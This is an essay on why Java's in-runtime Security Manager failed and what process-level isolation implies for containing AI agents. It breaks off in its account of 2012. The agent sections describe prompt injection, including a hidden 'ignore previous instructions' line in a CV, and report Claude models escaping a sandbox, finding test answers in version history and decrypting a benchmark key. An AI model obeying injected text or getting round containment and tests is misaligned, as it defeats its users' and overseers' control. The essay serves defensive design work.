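# Why language-level sandboxes failed and what that implies for containing AI agents

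## What a sandbox is and where its boundary can be enforced

A sandbox is an environment that limits what untrusted code can reach or change. Code is untrusted when the person running it has no good reason to rely on its author. Examples include a script in a web page, a plug-in from a stranger, and a command written by a language model. The computer's owner wants to use the code without giving it access to private files, such as tax returns.

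Java's Security Manager restricted what untrusted programs could do inside the Java runtime, the software that executes Java programs. Java's maintainers deprecated it in 2021 and permanently disabled it in 2025. In *JEP 486*, the proposal to disable it, Mullan and Buckley wrote that it had long ceased to be the main way of securing Java code on users' machines, that servers rarely used it, and that it took a lot of work to maintain. Web browsers, by contrast, still run code from unknown authors on nearly every page a person visits, and the major ones run it in separate operating-system processes with few rights.

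Java's sandbox is language-level, meaning that its checks run inside the language runtime, in the same process as the code they restrict. The browsers rely on process-level isolation, in which the operating system's kernel enforces the limits on a separate process. Most of what follows about containing AI agents depends on that difference.

### Processes, the kernel and memory safety

A process is a running program together with the memory the operating system has set aside for it. The kernel is the part of the operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. An ordinary process cannot read a disk or send data over a network by itself. It has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel for an operation such as opening a file or starting another program. The kernel either carries out the request or returns an error.

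The processor enforces this arrangement. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, describes the simplest version. A register in the processor holds the lowest memory address that the current program may use and the number of locations beyond it that the program may use. The hardware checks every memory reference against those two numbers. They can be changed only while a "privileged" bit is on, and an ordinary program can turn that bit on only with an instruction that simultaneously transfers control to a planned entry point in the supervisor (roughly, the kernel). A program can therefore get privileged work done, but it cannot choose which privileged code does it. Modern processors apply the same principle with more elaborate tables in place of the single pair of numbers.

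In a memory-safe language such as Java, a program can access only the objects it holds valid references to, and only in the ways their types permit. In C or C++, a mistake can let a program write past the end of a list into adjacent memory, and an attacker who controls the extra bytes can often take over the program.

Language-level sandboxes depend completely on memory safety. The checker and the untrusted code share memory, and only the rules of the language keep them apart, so code that breaks those rules even once can overwrite the checker. The kernel's checks do not depend on the process's memory safety, because the process cannot reach kernel memory even if an attacker has corrupted all of its own.

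### What the component that decides must be like

The standard for judging any such boundary comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson considered the main threat to be a "malicious user" who already had an account and could write programs to attack the machine from within. He proposed a reference monitor, which checks every access a program attempts against what the program's user is allowed to do. He required the monitor to be tamper-proof, to be invoked every time, for the operating system's own code as well as users' programs, and to be small enough that analysis and testing can show it is correct.

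The operating systems of the day failed the last condition badly. They contained 100,000 instructions or more, and much of that code had unrestricted access to memory, so Anderson concluded that all of it had to be correct for the system to withstand attack. Engineers now use the term "trusted computing base" for all the code that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Anderson also doubted that repairs could make a system secure, because attackers had broken into systems whose makers had added security afterwards or had assumed they were secure once every known bug was fixed.

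Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles apply directly here. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. Ordinary use does not exercise the paths an attacker would take, so it does not reveal mistakes in a protection mechanism the way it reveals other bugs. Somebody has to find them by reading the code line by line, which is practical only when there is little of it. Least privilege means that every program and every user should have only the rights the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or a break-in, and leaves fewer programs to audit when a right may have been misused. Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings and regarded a breach of one as a symptom that deserves a careful look, though many successful systems contain many such breaches.

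### The confused deputy and ambient authority

A monitor can meet all of Anderson's conditions and still permit the wrong action. *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what Hardy, its author, called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, in a directory named SYSX. Customers ran it on their own programs and could name a file to receive debugging output. To let the compiler record statistics on how people used the language, engineers gave it permission to write files in SYSX, which held both the statistics file and the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX,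 and the output overwrote the billing records.

Every check worked correctly, but the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who had started it and the licence for SYSX, and its request to open a file did not indicate which one the compiler was using. The compiler was a confused deputy, a privileged program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found problems with each. The compiler could not refuse every file in SYSX, because some customers had legitimate reasons to use files there, and a list of sensitive names would have had to be updated whenever somebody added a file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. At one point the rule for opening a file contained fourteen boolean operators. Hardy preferred capabilities,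 which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and permit its use. A customer who may not write to the billing file would then have no reference to it to give the compiler.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls the underlying condition ambient authority, meaning access that code has simply by running, without being given a specific right. By the paper's definition, the user of this authority exercises it but does not select it. The paper compares it to a world where doors have no keys and open automatically for anyone judged worthy. Unix file permissions work this way, since a program that calls `open()` supplies a file name but no credential. Removing ambient authority makes confusion avoidable, as Miller and colleagues argue, but does not rule it out. A program that tries every credential it holds until one works can still be confused as the compiler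 was.

Programs on a personal computer normally run with ambient authority. A program that a developer starts from a terminal can usually read whatever the developer can read, including passwords and access keys stored in files.

### A check in the runtime and a check in the kernel

Anderson's conditions apply to a reference monitor wherever it sits, but its position affects how much information it can use. A language runtime can track which routine called which and where each piece of code came from, so it can grant a file to one library and deny the same file to another library loaded beside it. The kernel receives only a system call from a process, such as a request to open a path for writing. Two libraries in the same process share its rights, and treating them differently requires splitting the program into several processes that exchange messages. Often one of these is a broker, a more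 privileged process that checks requests from a sandboxed process and carries out the ones it allows. Neither the runtime nor the kernel can check what an operation is for. The kernel, for example, treats a connection to a permitted server the same way whatever the bytes sent over it mean.

The finer view of a language-level sandbox comes with a larger trusted computing base. The sandbox depends on the interpreter or compiler, the code that enforces the language's types, the memory manager, every privileged library routine that untrusted code can call, and the kernel. Process-level isolation depends only on the kernel, the processor and any broker, but that is still a lot of code, since a modern general-purpose kernel is far larger than the systems that worried Anderson in 1972. Neither design fully meets his third condition. Designers of process-level sandboxes can at least reduce the part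 of the kernel that hostile code can reach by allowing the process only a few system calls.

The two designs differ most in what an attacker gains from a single bug. Code that escapes a language-level sandbox has the ambient authority of the whole process, which on a personal computer usually means access to everything the user can open. An attacker who takes over a properly confined process gets very few rights, and needs either a second bug, in the kernel or the broker, or a way to do harm with those rights. But if the first bug is in a part of the kernel that the process can call, that bug alone is enough to take over the entire machine. Designers can also run a language runtime inside a confined process, so that code that escapes the runtime is still confined by the process.

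Anderson had considered something close to a language-level sandbox. He wrote that forcing users to work through an interpreter takes away most of the tools of attack and reduces the threat, but doesn't eliminate it, because a user can still probe for flaws with nonsensical parameters, out-of-sequence commands and unexpected interruptions. He favoured hardware checks for systems on which users write general programs, but his stated reason was efficiency, so he was not quite predicting Java's security failures.

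### Agents, frameworks and prompt injection

An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or email. The model only produces text. An ordinary program, the agent framework, sends the model the user's task, checks the reply for a tool request, carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends everything back for the next step. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, likewise divides agent systems into a generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools.

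The material that goes back to the model includes web pages, emails and files written by people the user has never met. Prompt injection is text in this material that the model follows as if it were the user's instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model may comply.

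David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by guaranteeing that the database never interprets the field as a command. A language model has no equivalent safeguard, because it only predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, and instructions and data arrive in the same stream. He therefore describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". He thinks models may never be fixable in the way Hardy's compiler was, so the designer has to assume that an attacker can do whatever the model's tools can do. He advises relying more on deterministic safeguards outside the model than on keeping hostile text away from it.

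That advice leaves open where the safeguards should sit. There are three places to restrict an agent.

| Kind of limit | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| In-model restriction | An instruction never to delete files, or a second model that reviews each command | A model's judgement of the case in front of it |
| In-framework restriction | A list of permitted commands, or a restricted interpreter | The framework's code, and its authors' grasp of everything a permitted command can do |
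| Process-level isolation | A process that cannot open the network or the user's home directory | The kernel, any broker and the rules that somebody wrote for them |

Human approval, which NIST lists as a separate control, is usually a question the framework shows the user.

In-framework restrictions resemble Java's sandbox. They are checks in ordinary code, written by people who must foresee how a request could go wrong, inside a program that typically holds all of the user's authority. But hostile Java code ran in the same memory as its checker, whereas a model's output reaches the framework as text and cannot directly corrupt its memory. The danger begins when the framework executes a command that the model wrote, because the command runs with the framework's rights unless something else confines it. To judge whether these newer checks will fail as Java's did, and whether the browsers'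 record justifies relying on the operating system instead, we need to know why the two older designs fared as they did.

### A misled agent and an agent with aims of its own

The answer also depends on which of two threats the sandbox must contain. In the first, an agent acting on someone's behalf is misled by text from someone else. NIST calls this agent hijacking. The attacker is outside and has to get text to the model, which gives the defender a point at which to intervene. David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to the level of a party's while it processes that party's text. An agent reading mail from strangers would then have no access to tools that a stranger should not use.

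In the second case, nobody has misled the agent, and it pursues unwanted actions anyway. NIST counts this as a separate security risk and mentions models that game the specification of a task or pursue misaligned objectives. Anthropic's engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* reports some mild examples. Its Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and worked out which benchmark they were being tested on and decrypted its answer key. The company says more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Filtering hostile text does not help here, because there is none. The Willison and Bista rule does not help either when the text the agent is processing comes from its own user. This agent is closer to Anderson's malicious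 user, someone already inside the system who can write programs, than to Hardy's compiler.

An attacker can tamper with a model before its release by poisoning the training data or planting a backdoor. This case falls between the two, because an outsider caused the fault, but the fault is already in the model when the agent runs.

The distinction matters most for in-model restrictions. An agent's own judgement is no safeguard when that judgement is faulty, and a separate classifier helps only to the extent that it does not have the same fault. Limits in the framework or the kernel apply to a request regardless of what prompted it. Anthropic gives the example of credentials that never enter the sandbox and so cannot be extracted from it, whether the cause is a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker.

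## 1996 to 2003: Java's sandbox and how stack inspection works

Sun Microsystems released Java in 1995 as part of HotJava, a web browser that could download and run small programs, called applets, from web pages. Netscape soon licensed the language for Navigator, then the leading browser. Applets could provide animations and chat windows that plain web pages could not, but they also allowed a stranger's program to start when a user simply visited a page.

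### From one dividing line to permissions for each piece of code

The first Java sandbox completely trusted code installed on the user's machine and confined code that arrived over the network. In Netscape's browser, an applet had no access to files and could connect only to the server it came from. Library routines had to call the Security Manager for permission before opening a file or a connection. Java 1.0 had only eight core packages (groups of library classes whose names begin with `java.`), and *JEP 411* (2021), the OpenJDK proposal that deprecated the Security Manager, says this small size made the arrangement feasible.

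The line soon proved too coarse, because some applets had good reasons to open files. Java 1.1 therefore introduced signed applets. A developer attached a digital signature, and if the user's machine recognised the key as trusted, the applet ran with all the rights of local code. But a signature only identifies who signed a program. It doesn't show that the program is free of bugs. Java 1.1 also added features that all trusted code could use: database connections, calls to programs on other machines, reflection (finding and using classes by name while a program runs) and serialization (turning objects into bytes and back).

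Java 1.2, released in 1998, dropped the built-in distinction between local and remote code. Users or administrators could now grant specific permissions to specific code, so a program on the local disk could in principle have fewer rights than an applet. According to OpenJDK, the Security Manager was now meant to limit the damage from accidental flaws in local code as well as stop malicious remote code. In practice, the protection against flaws in local code was optional. Browsers installed a Security Manager for applets, but a Java program started from the command line ran without one unless the user or the program asked for it.

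### The machinery under the checks

In *HotJava: The Security Story*, Sun promised "layers of interlocking facilities". The lowest layers kept untrusted code from breaking the rules of the language.

A Java compiler translates source code into bytecode, instructions for the Java runtime that work on any processor. An attacker can write bytecode by hand and so bypass the compiler's checks of the language's rules. The browser's bytecode verifier therefore examines each class before it runs and rejects code that would, for example, treat a number as a reference to an object. The runtime makes other checks, such as whether an index lies inside an array, while the program runs.

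The class loader fetches the bytecode and turns it into classes. Each loader keeps its own set of names, so applets from two pages can both contain a class called `Game`, and the runtime treats the two as different types. A loader normally checks its parent for a class before looking elsewhere, which prevents an applet from substituting its own version of a system class, such as the one that opens files.

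The Security Manager sits above these layers. A library routine consults it roughly like this:

```
manager = System.getSecurityManager()
if manager is not null:
    manager.checkPermission(write access to this file)
open the file
```

If there is no manager, the routine skips the check. The runtime keeps its reference to the manager in a private field named `security` in the class `System`, and only the language's rules stop other classes from accessing it. *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (2016), by Holzinger, Triller and colleagues, explains how an attacker can get around those rules. An attacker can write a class with its own `security` field and set that field to null, which is harmless. But if a type confusion bug makes the runtime mistake the attacker's class for `System`, the same instruction removes the Security Manager, and every check disappears.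 The sandbox therefore depended on type safety and private fields holding without exception.

### The flaws found in 1996

Java's sandbox restrictions did not hold for long. *Java Security* (Dean, Felten and Wallach, 1996) reported flaws in Netscape Navigator 2.0, Sun's Java Development Kit 1.0 and an early release of HotJava.

One flaw was in how Java enforced the rule that an applet may connect only to its own server. The runtime looked up the numeric addresses of the applet's home server and of the machine the applet wanted to reach, and allowed the connection if the two lists shared an address. But an attacker could run the name server that supplied the second list and have it return both the victim's address and the home server's. The applet could then connect to the victim, even if the victim was behind a company firewall. Dean and colleagues built an applet that used this flaw to exploit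 an old hole in a mail server and run commands on it. The fault was in the comparison, so a broker in a separate process that compared addresses the same way would also have allowed the connection.

A second attack was specific to language-level protection. Applets were not allowed to create class loaders, because a loader decides which class each name refers to. The constructor of `ClassLoader` (the routine that sets up a new object) therefore threw an exception when an applet called it. The Java language does not let a subclass catch an exception from its parent's constructor, but the verifier accepted bytecode that did, which left the applet with a working loader. The loader could then resolve the name `C` to one class for one piece of code and to a different class for another, so an object passed between the two changed type. Dean and colleagues could use this to read and set any non-static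 variable, call any method, and alter the Security Manager's private variables, including the one it used to decide where a class had come from.

David Hopwood found a third route. The runtime turned the dots in a package name into slashes to find the matching file, and a name that began with a slash could point anywhere on the disk. The runtime treated code loaded this way as local and therefore trusted it. Netscape's cache saved downloaded files to the disk, so an applet could get its own hostile file cached and then load it as trusted code.

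Sun and Netscape patched individual flaws, but Dean and colleagues thought the design would keep producing them. They judged the Security Manager against Anderson's 1972 conditions for a reference monitor, and it failed all three. It was not always invoked, because library programmers had to remember to call it, and access was allowed wherever they forgot. The class loader attack showed that it was not tamper-proof. Nobody could verify it, because Java had no formal definition of what a program means or of its type system. Nor had anyone identified Java's trusted computing base, which was spread across the verifier, the interpreter, the libraries and, in HotJava, the browser. They also cited an example from Anderson's report, in which a single overlooked construct, the assigned GOTO, completely broke an attempt to build a secure subset of Fortran.

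"Java Security: From HotJava to Netscape and Beyond" (1996) concluded that Java would probably need significant redesign of its language, bytecode format and runtime. It also conjectured that competing systems would have done no better under the same scrutiny, so the findings do not show that Java's designers were unusually careless.

### Protection domains and the stack walk

The Java 1.2 redesign took a different approach. *Implementing Protection Domains in the Java Development Kit 1.2* (Gong and Schemers, 1998) describes a new permission system that Sun built without changing the Java virtual machine, the part of the runtime that executes bytecode. The system gave much finer control over who could do what, but it still depended on the machinery that Dean and colleagues had attacked.

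In the new system, every class belongs to one protection domain, a group of classes that share a set of permissions. The class loader assigns the domain based on the class's origin, which is the web address or directory it came from and the keys used to sign it. A policy file maps origins to permissions. One entry in Gong and Schemers' sample policy lets any code from a certain web directory read and write files in `/tmp` and connect to machines at `sun.com`. A class that matches several entries gets the permissions from all of them.

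A permission usually names a target and an action, such as reading `/tmp/*`. Each type of permission has an `implies` method that checks whether it covers a given request, so permission to read `/tmp/*` covers a request to read `/tmp/x.txt`. The runtime always calls this method on the granted permission, not the requested one, because the code making the request could have supplied a version that wrongly approves the request.

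The Java runtime must also determine whose permissions count. An applet cannot open a file directly. It calls a library class, which may call another, until a trusted system class makes the system call. If the runtime checked only that last class, every request would succeed. Early Security Managers looked for downloaded code among the callers, but they distinguished only system code from applet code. Java 1.2 generalised this search into what is now called stack inspection.

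The call stack is the runtime's record of which routine called which, with one entry, or frame, for each call that has not yet returned. When a library routine asks for a permission check, the runtime walks the stack from the newest frame to the oldest. Without some later refinements, the algorithm in Oracle's *Java SE Platform Security Architecture* comes down to this:

```
checkPermission(p):
    for each frame, newest first:
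        if the frame's domain lacks p:
            deny
        if the frame is marked privileged:
            allow
    if the parent thread's saved context lacks p:
        deny
    allow
```

By default, every caller on the stack must hold the permission. When trusted code needs to do something its caller may not, it passes the operation to a method called `doPrivileged`, which marks the trusted code's frame as privileged. The stack walk stops at that frame, and the mark disappears when the operation finishes. An earlier version of the design had separate calls to begin and end the privilege, and Sun had to add protection for programmers who forgot the second call.

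Number the frames 1 to n from oldest to newest, and let P(i) be the permissions of frame i's domain. If k is the newest privileged frame, or 1 if there is none, the code's effective permissions are

P(k) ∩ P(k+1) ∩ … ∩ P(n),

intersected with the parent thread's saved permissions if the walk reaches the bottom of the stack. Code cannot gain rights by calling something more powerful, or by being called by it. `doPrivileged` cannot add a permission the code lacks either, because the walk tests a frame's own permissions before it looks at the mark.

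Java saves this context because programs can start new threads, which are separate lines of execution with their own stacks. Otherwise, an applet's request could be passed to a new thread whose stack has no record of the applet.

Sun's measurements in 1997 suggested that the delay from a stack walk was tolerable. On a workstation of the time, Gong and Schemers timed a check at about 175 microseconds with four domains on the stack and 334 microseconds with twenty-two. The longer check took about 1,400 microseconds without shortcuts such as skipping repeated domains and system code.

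The new classes came to only about 5,000 lines. However, all the system code in Java 1.2 belonged to a single domain with every permission, so a mistake in any system class could expose everything. Gong and Schemers suggested splitting that domain, for example by giving file code no network permissions.

### One request, three outcomes

Suppose an applet wants to display some text, and the library that draws text needs a font file. Oracle's documentation uses a similar case to explain why `doPrivileged` exists. When the file API asks for a check, the stack holds three frames:

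| Frame, newest first | What it is doing | May it read `/fonts/serif.ttf`? |
|---|---|---|
| File API | Opening the file | Yes, as system code |
| Text library | Loading the font | Yes, the policy lets it read all files |
| Applet | Asking for text on the screen | No |

In the first version, the library opens the file. The stack walk passes the file API and the library, then reaches the applet, which lacks permission, so Java denies the request. The refusal is safe but unhelpful, since drawing text in an ordinary font does no harm.

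In the second version, the library's developers put the line that opens the font inside `doPrivileged`. The walk passes the file API and stops at the library, which has both the permission and a privileged mark. The applet's lack of permission no longer matters, because the library's developers have vouched for this use of the file. They have to keep the open file inside the library, because Java checks permission when a program opens a file, and an applet that received the open file could read it without another check.

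The third version contains the mistake. To support custom fonts, the routine now accepts a file name from its caller, opens that file inside `doPrivileged` and returns the contents. The applet asks for `/home/user/tax-return.txt`. The stack has the same three frames, and the walk stops at the library's mark and allows the request because the library has permission to read all files. The library has become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Stack inspection exists largely to prevent this, but trusted code loses that protection when it calls `doPrivileged` and has to protect itself.

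A coding rule from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University warns against this pattern and says the library should either hard-code the file name or check it before opening the file. Checking is difficult because many different strings can name the same file, and a path containing `../` can lead outside a permitted directory. A caller can also control the file name without passing it as an argument. *Beyond Stack Inspection* (Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann, 2007) gives the example of a logging class that keeps the name of its log file in a public variable. An untrusted caller changes the variable and calls a method that takes no arguments, and the class then overwrites a file of the caller's choice.

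In 2014, Java 8 added a better repair, which Gong and Schemers had suggested in 1998. A library can now assert only named permissions, such as reading files under `/fonts`. If the applet requests the tax return, the walk reaches the library's mark, which doesn't cover that file, and continues to the applet, where the check fails. Oracle says this form is generally safer but less efficient, so simple or performance-critical code might not use it. The older form, which asserts all the library's permissions, remained available.

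### Stack inspection as a logic of authorisation

Critics called stack inspection an ad hoc trick that depended on Java's implementation. In response, *Understanding Java Stack Inspection* (Wallach and Felten, 1998) translated stack inspection into a logic that Abadi, Burrows, Lampson and Plotkin had designed for reasoning about access control.

In this logic, a principal is anything that can authorise an action, such as a person, a cryptographic key or a stack frame. "A says s" means that principal A supports statement s. "A ⇒ B", read as "A speaks for B", means that B supports whatever A supports. Ok(T) is the statement that access to resource T should go ahead. Each resource is also a principal with authority over itself, so "T says Ok(T)" establishes Ok(T). The policy consists of a statement "A ⇒ T" for each principal A that may use a resource T.

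Let T be reading the font file, L the library's frame and A the applet's. When the library marks itself as privileged, its frame gains the statement Ok(T). When it then calls the file API, the new frame receives "L says Ok(T)". The policy contains L ⇒ T (L speaks for T), so "T says Ok(T)" follows, and therefore Ok(T). If the library doesn't mark itself as privileged, Sun's version of the system starts the oldest frame with Ok(T), and each call adds the caller's name in front. The file API's frame then receives "L says that A says Ok(T)". Ok(T) follows from this only if both L and A speak for T, and A does not.

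In Netscape's version, the oldest stack frame started with no privileges, so a request failed unless some code on the stack had explicitly enabled the privilege. Sun's and Microsoft's versions allowed a request when every caller had the privilege, even if none had explicitly enabled it.

Wallach and Felten proved that their decision procedure gives the same answers as the stack walk, and that it allows a request only if Ok(T) can be proved in the logic. They believed that it also allows every request for which Ok(T) can be proved, but could not fully prove this. If they were wrong, Java would sometimes refuse a legitimate request but would never grant an unauthorised one.

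This gave stack inspection a much stronger basis, but the theorem assumes that the virtual machine keeps types and frames intact, although the class loader attack had shown that this could fail. It also takes the policy and the library's endorsement as given. In the tax return example, the library has endorsed reading the file and the policy allows the library to read it, so the proof still holds.

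Wallach and Felten also put the translation to practical use. They showed that a frame's statements can take only a finite number of forms, so a program can pass them as an extra argument to every routine. A tool can rewrite bytecode to do this as the code loads, so the program no longer needs a special stack search. They called this technique security-passing style.

### Code that has already returned

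A stack holds only calls that are still in progress. If routine A calls B, B returns, and A then calls C, the stack during C contains A and C but not B, even though B may have determined what C does.

*Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) illustrates the gap with a trusted program that calls a plug-in to get the name of a temporary file, then deletes that file. The plug-in has no permission to access files, but it returns the name of the password file. By the time the file API checks permissions, the plug-in is no longer on the stack, so the stack walk finds only trusted code and the program deletes the password file.

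The program need not even see the file name. In another of their examples, untrusted code returns an object of a trusted class with a file name hidden inside, and the program deletes the file just by starting the task that the object represents. An exception can carry untrusted influence in the same way, because the stack that showed where it came from is gone by the time the handler runs. Requiring A to check everything B returns may mean rewriting an old library that was written without this danger in mind, and one attraction of stack inspection was that such code did not have to be rewritten.

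Abadi and Fournet proposed that the runtime should remember what has run. It keeps a variable holding the current rights, and whenever a piece of code runs, it applies the rule

current rights := current rights ∩ that code's own rights.

The reduction remains after the code returns. In the plug-in example, the current rights lose all file access when the plug-in runs, so the later deletion fails. Code written with this in mind can explicitly restore rights, up to the limit of its own. The paper offers two constructs for this. `Grant` resembles `doPrivileged` and is meant for trusted code that runs on behalf of less trusted code. A programmer who wraps a call to less trusted code in `Accept` takes responsibility for checking the result. Putting `Accept` around every call that could lower the current rights reproduces ordinary stack inspection.

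The safe case thus becomes the default, and each exception appears in the code, where an auditor can examine it. Under the same policy, the history-based design never grants more rights than stack inspection would, so an existing program might fail more often but would be at least as secure. Abadi and Fournet built parts of the design for Microsoft's Common Language Runtime, which also used stack inspection, but did not fully integrate it or measure it in detail.

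An agent that has just read a web page is in much the same position as the program that consulted the plug-in, because the page's text may still determine what the agent does next. The Willison and Bista rule, which lowers a model's privileges while it processes a less trusted party's text, is similar to Abadi and Fournet's approach.

A serious practical drawback of history-based control is that it can block harmless operations. Pistoia and colleagues show this with a small program that calls an untrusted routine to print a start-up message, then opens a file whose name is written in the program itself. The untrusted routine has no influence on which file is opened, yet the runtime refuses to open it because the routine ran first. If the two calls are swapped, the program works. In a large application, such a failure might appear only when components run in an unusual order. Using `Grant`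 avoids the refusal, but it also allows the program to open a file whose name untrusted code did supply.

Their alternative attaches a label to each value, recording the permissions of the code that influenced it. A check then examines the labels on the values the operation uses as well as the callers on the stack. It would reject the plug-in's file name, and the start-up message would do no harm. However, the runtime has to track influence through every assignment and branch. Java adopted neither remedy and kept relying on stack inspection.

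## 2003 to 2016: How the bypasses of Java's sandbox accumulated

Most of the later attacks that broke Java's sandbox went around the stack walk. The best evidence comes from Holzinger and colleagues, who gathered 87 public exploits (working attack programs) for flaws catalogued between 2003 and 2013. They ran each one in isolation, discarded those that failed, reduced the rest to their essential code and merged duplicates, which left 61. Of these, 56 were full bypasses, which generally let the attacker run any code with the rights of the user who had started Java. Three leaked information, and two could only disrupt the machine or the program.

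### What the exploits had in common

The researchers broke each exploit into steps and looked for weaknesses that at least a tenth of the exploits shared. They found nine.

| Weakness | Exploits using it, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Use of restricted classes, which are internal library classes that Java hides from untrusted code | 32 |
| Loading classes that should have been out of reach | 31 |
| Defining a new class that holds every permission | 31 |
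| Access to hidden fields and methods through reflection | 28 |
| Confused deputies in Java's own library | 22 |
| Methods that adjust their behaviour to their immediate caller | 22 |
| Method handles, a newer relative of reflection | 21 |
| Serialization flaws and type confusion | 9 |
| Privileged code execution, in which an attacker's request passes a full permission check | 7 |

The numbers add up to far more than 61 because an exploit could use several weaknesses. The most common pattern, found in 31 exploits, was to obtain a restricted class, get access to its methods and then call them. Another 28 exploits needed only one flaw.

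The sample leaves out flaws that attackers kept secret or that vendors found and fixed quietly. Security Explorations, a small Polish research firm, supplied 52 of the 87 exploits, and many of those were demonstrations written for the vendors. Its 2012 technical report, *Security Vulnerabilities in Java SE*, says the firm's research that year covered only a few areas, chiefly reflection and class loaders. The table therefore probably overstates reflection's role in Java's flaws as a whole. It is good evidence that each route existed and worked repeatedly, but not of how often criminals used it.

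### Methods that checked only one caller

Stack inspection was supposed to cover every caller, but some library methods skipped it if their immediate caller belonged to Java's own library. OpenJDK calls a method "caller-sensitive" if its behaviour depends on its immediate caller.

These shortcuts saved library programmers from having to elevate privileges explicitly, and they avoided the cost of a stack walk. Holzinger, Hermann and colleagues, in *Hardening Java's Access Control by Abolishing Implicit Privilege Elevation*, a 2017 follow-up to the exploit study, show the danger with an invented example. Simplified further, it looks like this:

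```
openFile(name):
    if the immediate caller is not library code:
        checkPermission(read name)
    open the file and return it

openFileFromRoot(name):        (added to the library years later)
    return openFile("/" + name)
```

`openFile` is safe as long as every library routine that calls it is careful. `openFileFromRoot` lets an applet read files it has no permission to read, though it looks harmless. When an applet calls it, the immediate caller of `openFile` is library code, so `openFile` skips the permission check and the applet receives the file. A check that walked the stack would have found the applet in the next frame and denied access.

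The programmer who wrote the second method created a confused deputy without doing anything that looked like granting a privilege. A reviewer can search the code for `doPrivileged`, but a shortcut elevates privileges implicitly, and nothing in the code that benefits from it shows this.

Reflection greatly increased the number of possible deputies, because many library classes used it with names or arguments that their callers could influence. An attacker who controlled those inputs could make a library class call a method on the attacker's behalf, and the call would appear to come from trusted code.

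Nine exploits relied on library classes that shared a subtle mistake. Each class let its caller choose a method but always ran it on the class's own object, which seemed to restrict the caller to that class. Java's static methods belong to no object, however, and the reflection routine ignored the object when it ran one. The restriction therefore had no effect on static methods, including some of the most sensitive in the library. Holzinger and colleagues blamed the reflection routine for silently ignoring an argument that programmers relied on.

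Method handles, introduced in Java 7 in 2011, brought a related problem. To find the real caller of a reflective call, the runtime has to skip the stack frames that belong to the reflection machinery. In four exploits, it failed to skip one of these frames and treated a library wrapper as the caller.

Twenty-two exploits used confused deputies that benefited from implicit elevation, while only four abused library code that had explicitly elevated its privileges and then called a method of the attacker's choosing. All four were specific to IBM's version of Java. Three more exploits got past the full stack walk by having a thread run the attacker's instructions while only system classes were on its stack. Abadi and Fournet had warned in 2003 that code can influence what runs later without leaving a frame on the stack. Holzinger and colleagues took the numbers as a sign that explicit elevation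 is easier to control, though they wanted more thorough studies. The numbers are not adjusted for how many places in the library used each kind of elevation.

Some of the shortcuts depended on an exact arrangement of the call stack. One permission method in Java 7 counted frames and treated the fourth as the code it had to check. Inserting a wrapper anywhere in the sequence would have made it check the wrong code, so the source included a comment instructing maintainers not to refactor.

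### Restricted classes and the field that held the monitor

An attacker who could make requests under a library class's identity gained the most by requesting a restricted class. Java's library contains internal classes that can define new code with every permission or bypass the limits on access to private fields. Java kept a list of the packages that held such classes and blocked untrusted code from loading anything in them.

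Java refused access mainly when code tried to obtain a restricted class. Code that already had a reference to the class could usually use it without further checks, so the reference worked as a capability. Hardy had recommended capabilities as a cure for confused deputies, but they work only if trusted code never gives one to the wrong party. Java's library repeatedly gave them to untrusted code. Untrusted code could reach one restricted class, `SunToolkit`, without exploiting any flaw, because a publicly available object belonged to one of its subclasses.

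A class called `sun.misc.Unsafe` was especially useful to attackers because it can read and write raw memory and define fully privileged classes. Gowdiak (2016), the founder of Security Explorations, called it Java's "official backdoor" in the conference talk *Java in(security)* and said that dozens of sandbox escapes had used it since 2005.

Twenty-two exploits used restricted classes to define a class that the attacker had written and give it every permission. The runtime then trusted the new class as much as the library, so the class could mark its own stack frame as privileged and pass any check the stack walk made.

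Attackers achieved similar results with type confusion and serialization. Type confusion gave them access to private fields. With serialization, they could write the bytes from which Java rebuilt an object and so put the object in a state that its class would not normally allow.

Most full bypasses ended by switching off the Security Manager, which attackers did by setting the private field that referred to it to null. Sun had good reason to let the library work without a manager, since ordinary programs ran that way, but this meant that every library routine already supported the state an attacker wanted to reach. The researchers could test bypass exploits automatically by installing a manager, running the exploit and checking whether the field was null afterwards.

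Few of these attacks needed to corrupt memory the way attacks on C programs do. According to *Java SE*, Security Explorations' project page, 59 of the issues the firm had found were pure Java bugs and only one could corrupt memory. The firm's demonstrations therefore worked reliably on any operating system with the affected Java version, and defences that randomise a program's memory layout did little to stop them.

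The firm described Java as one of the most difficult technologies it had attacked, since a full escape usually required combining two or more flaws. Small flaws were therefore important, but vendors did not always treat them that way. Apple classed one flaw in its QuickTime software for Java as only a "hardening" issue because an attacker also needed a flaw in Oracle's code to exploit it.

### The attacks of 2012 and 2013

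Oracle acquired Java when it bought Sun in 2010, and by 2012 it counted about 1.1 billion desktop computers with Java installed. In April 2012 Security Explorations reported 29 flaws to Oracle that it had found in about three months of work. Oracle fixed three in June and planned to fix the rest in its scheduled updates of October 2012 and February 2013.
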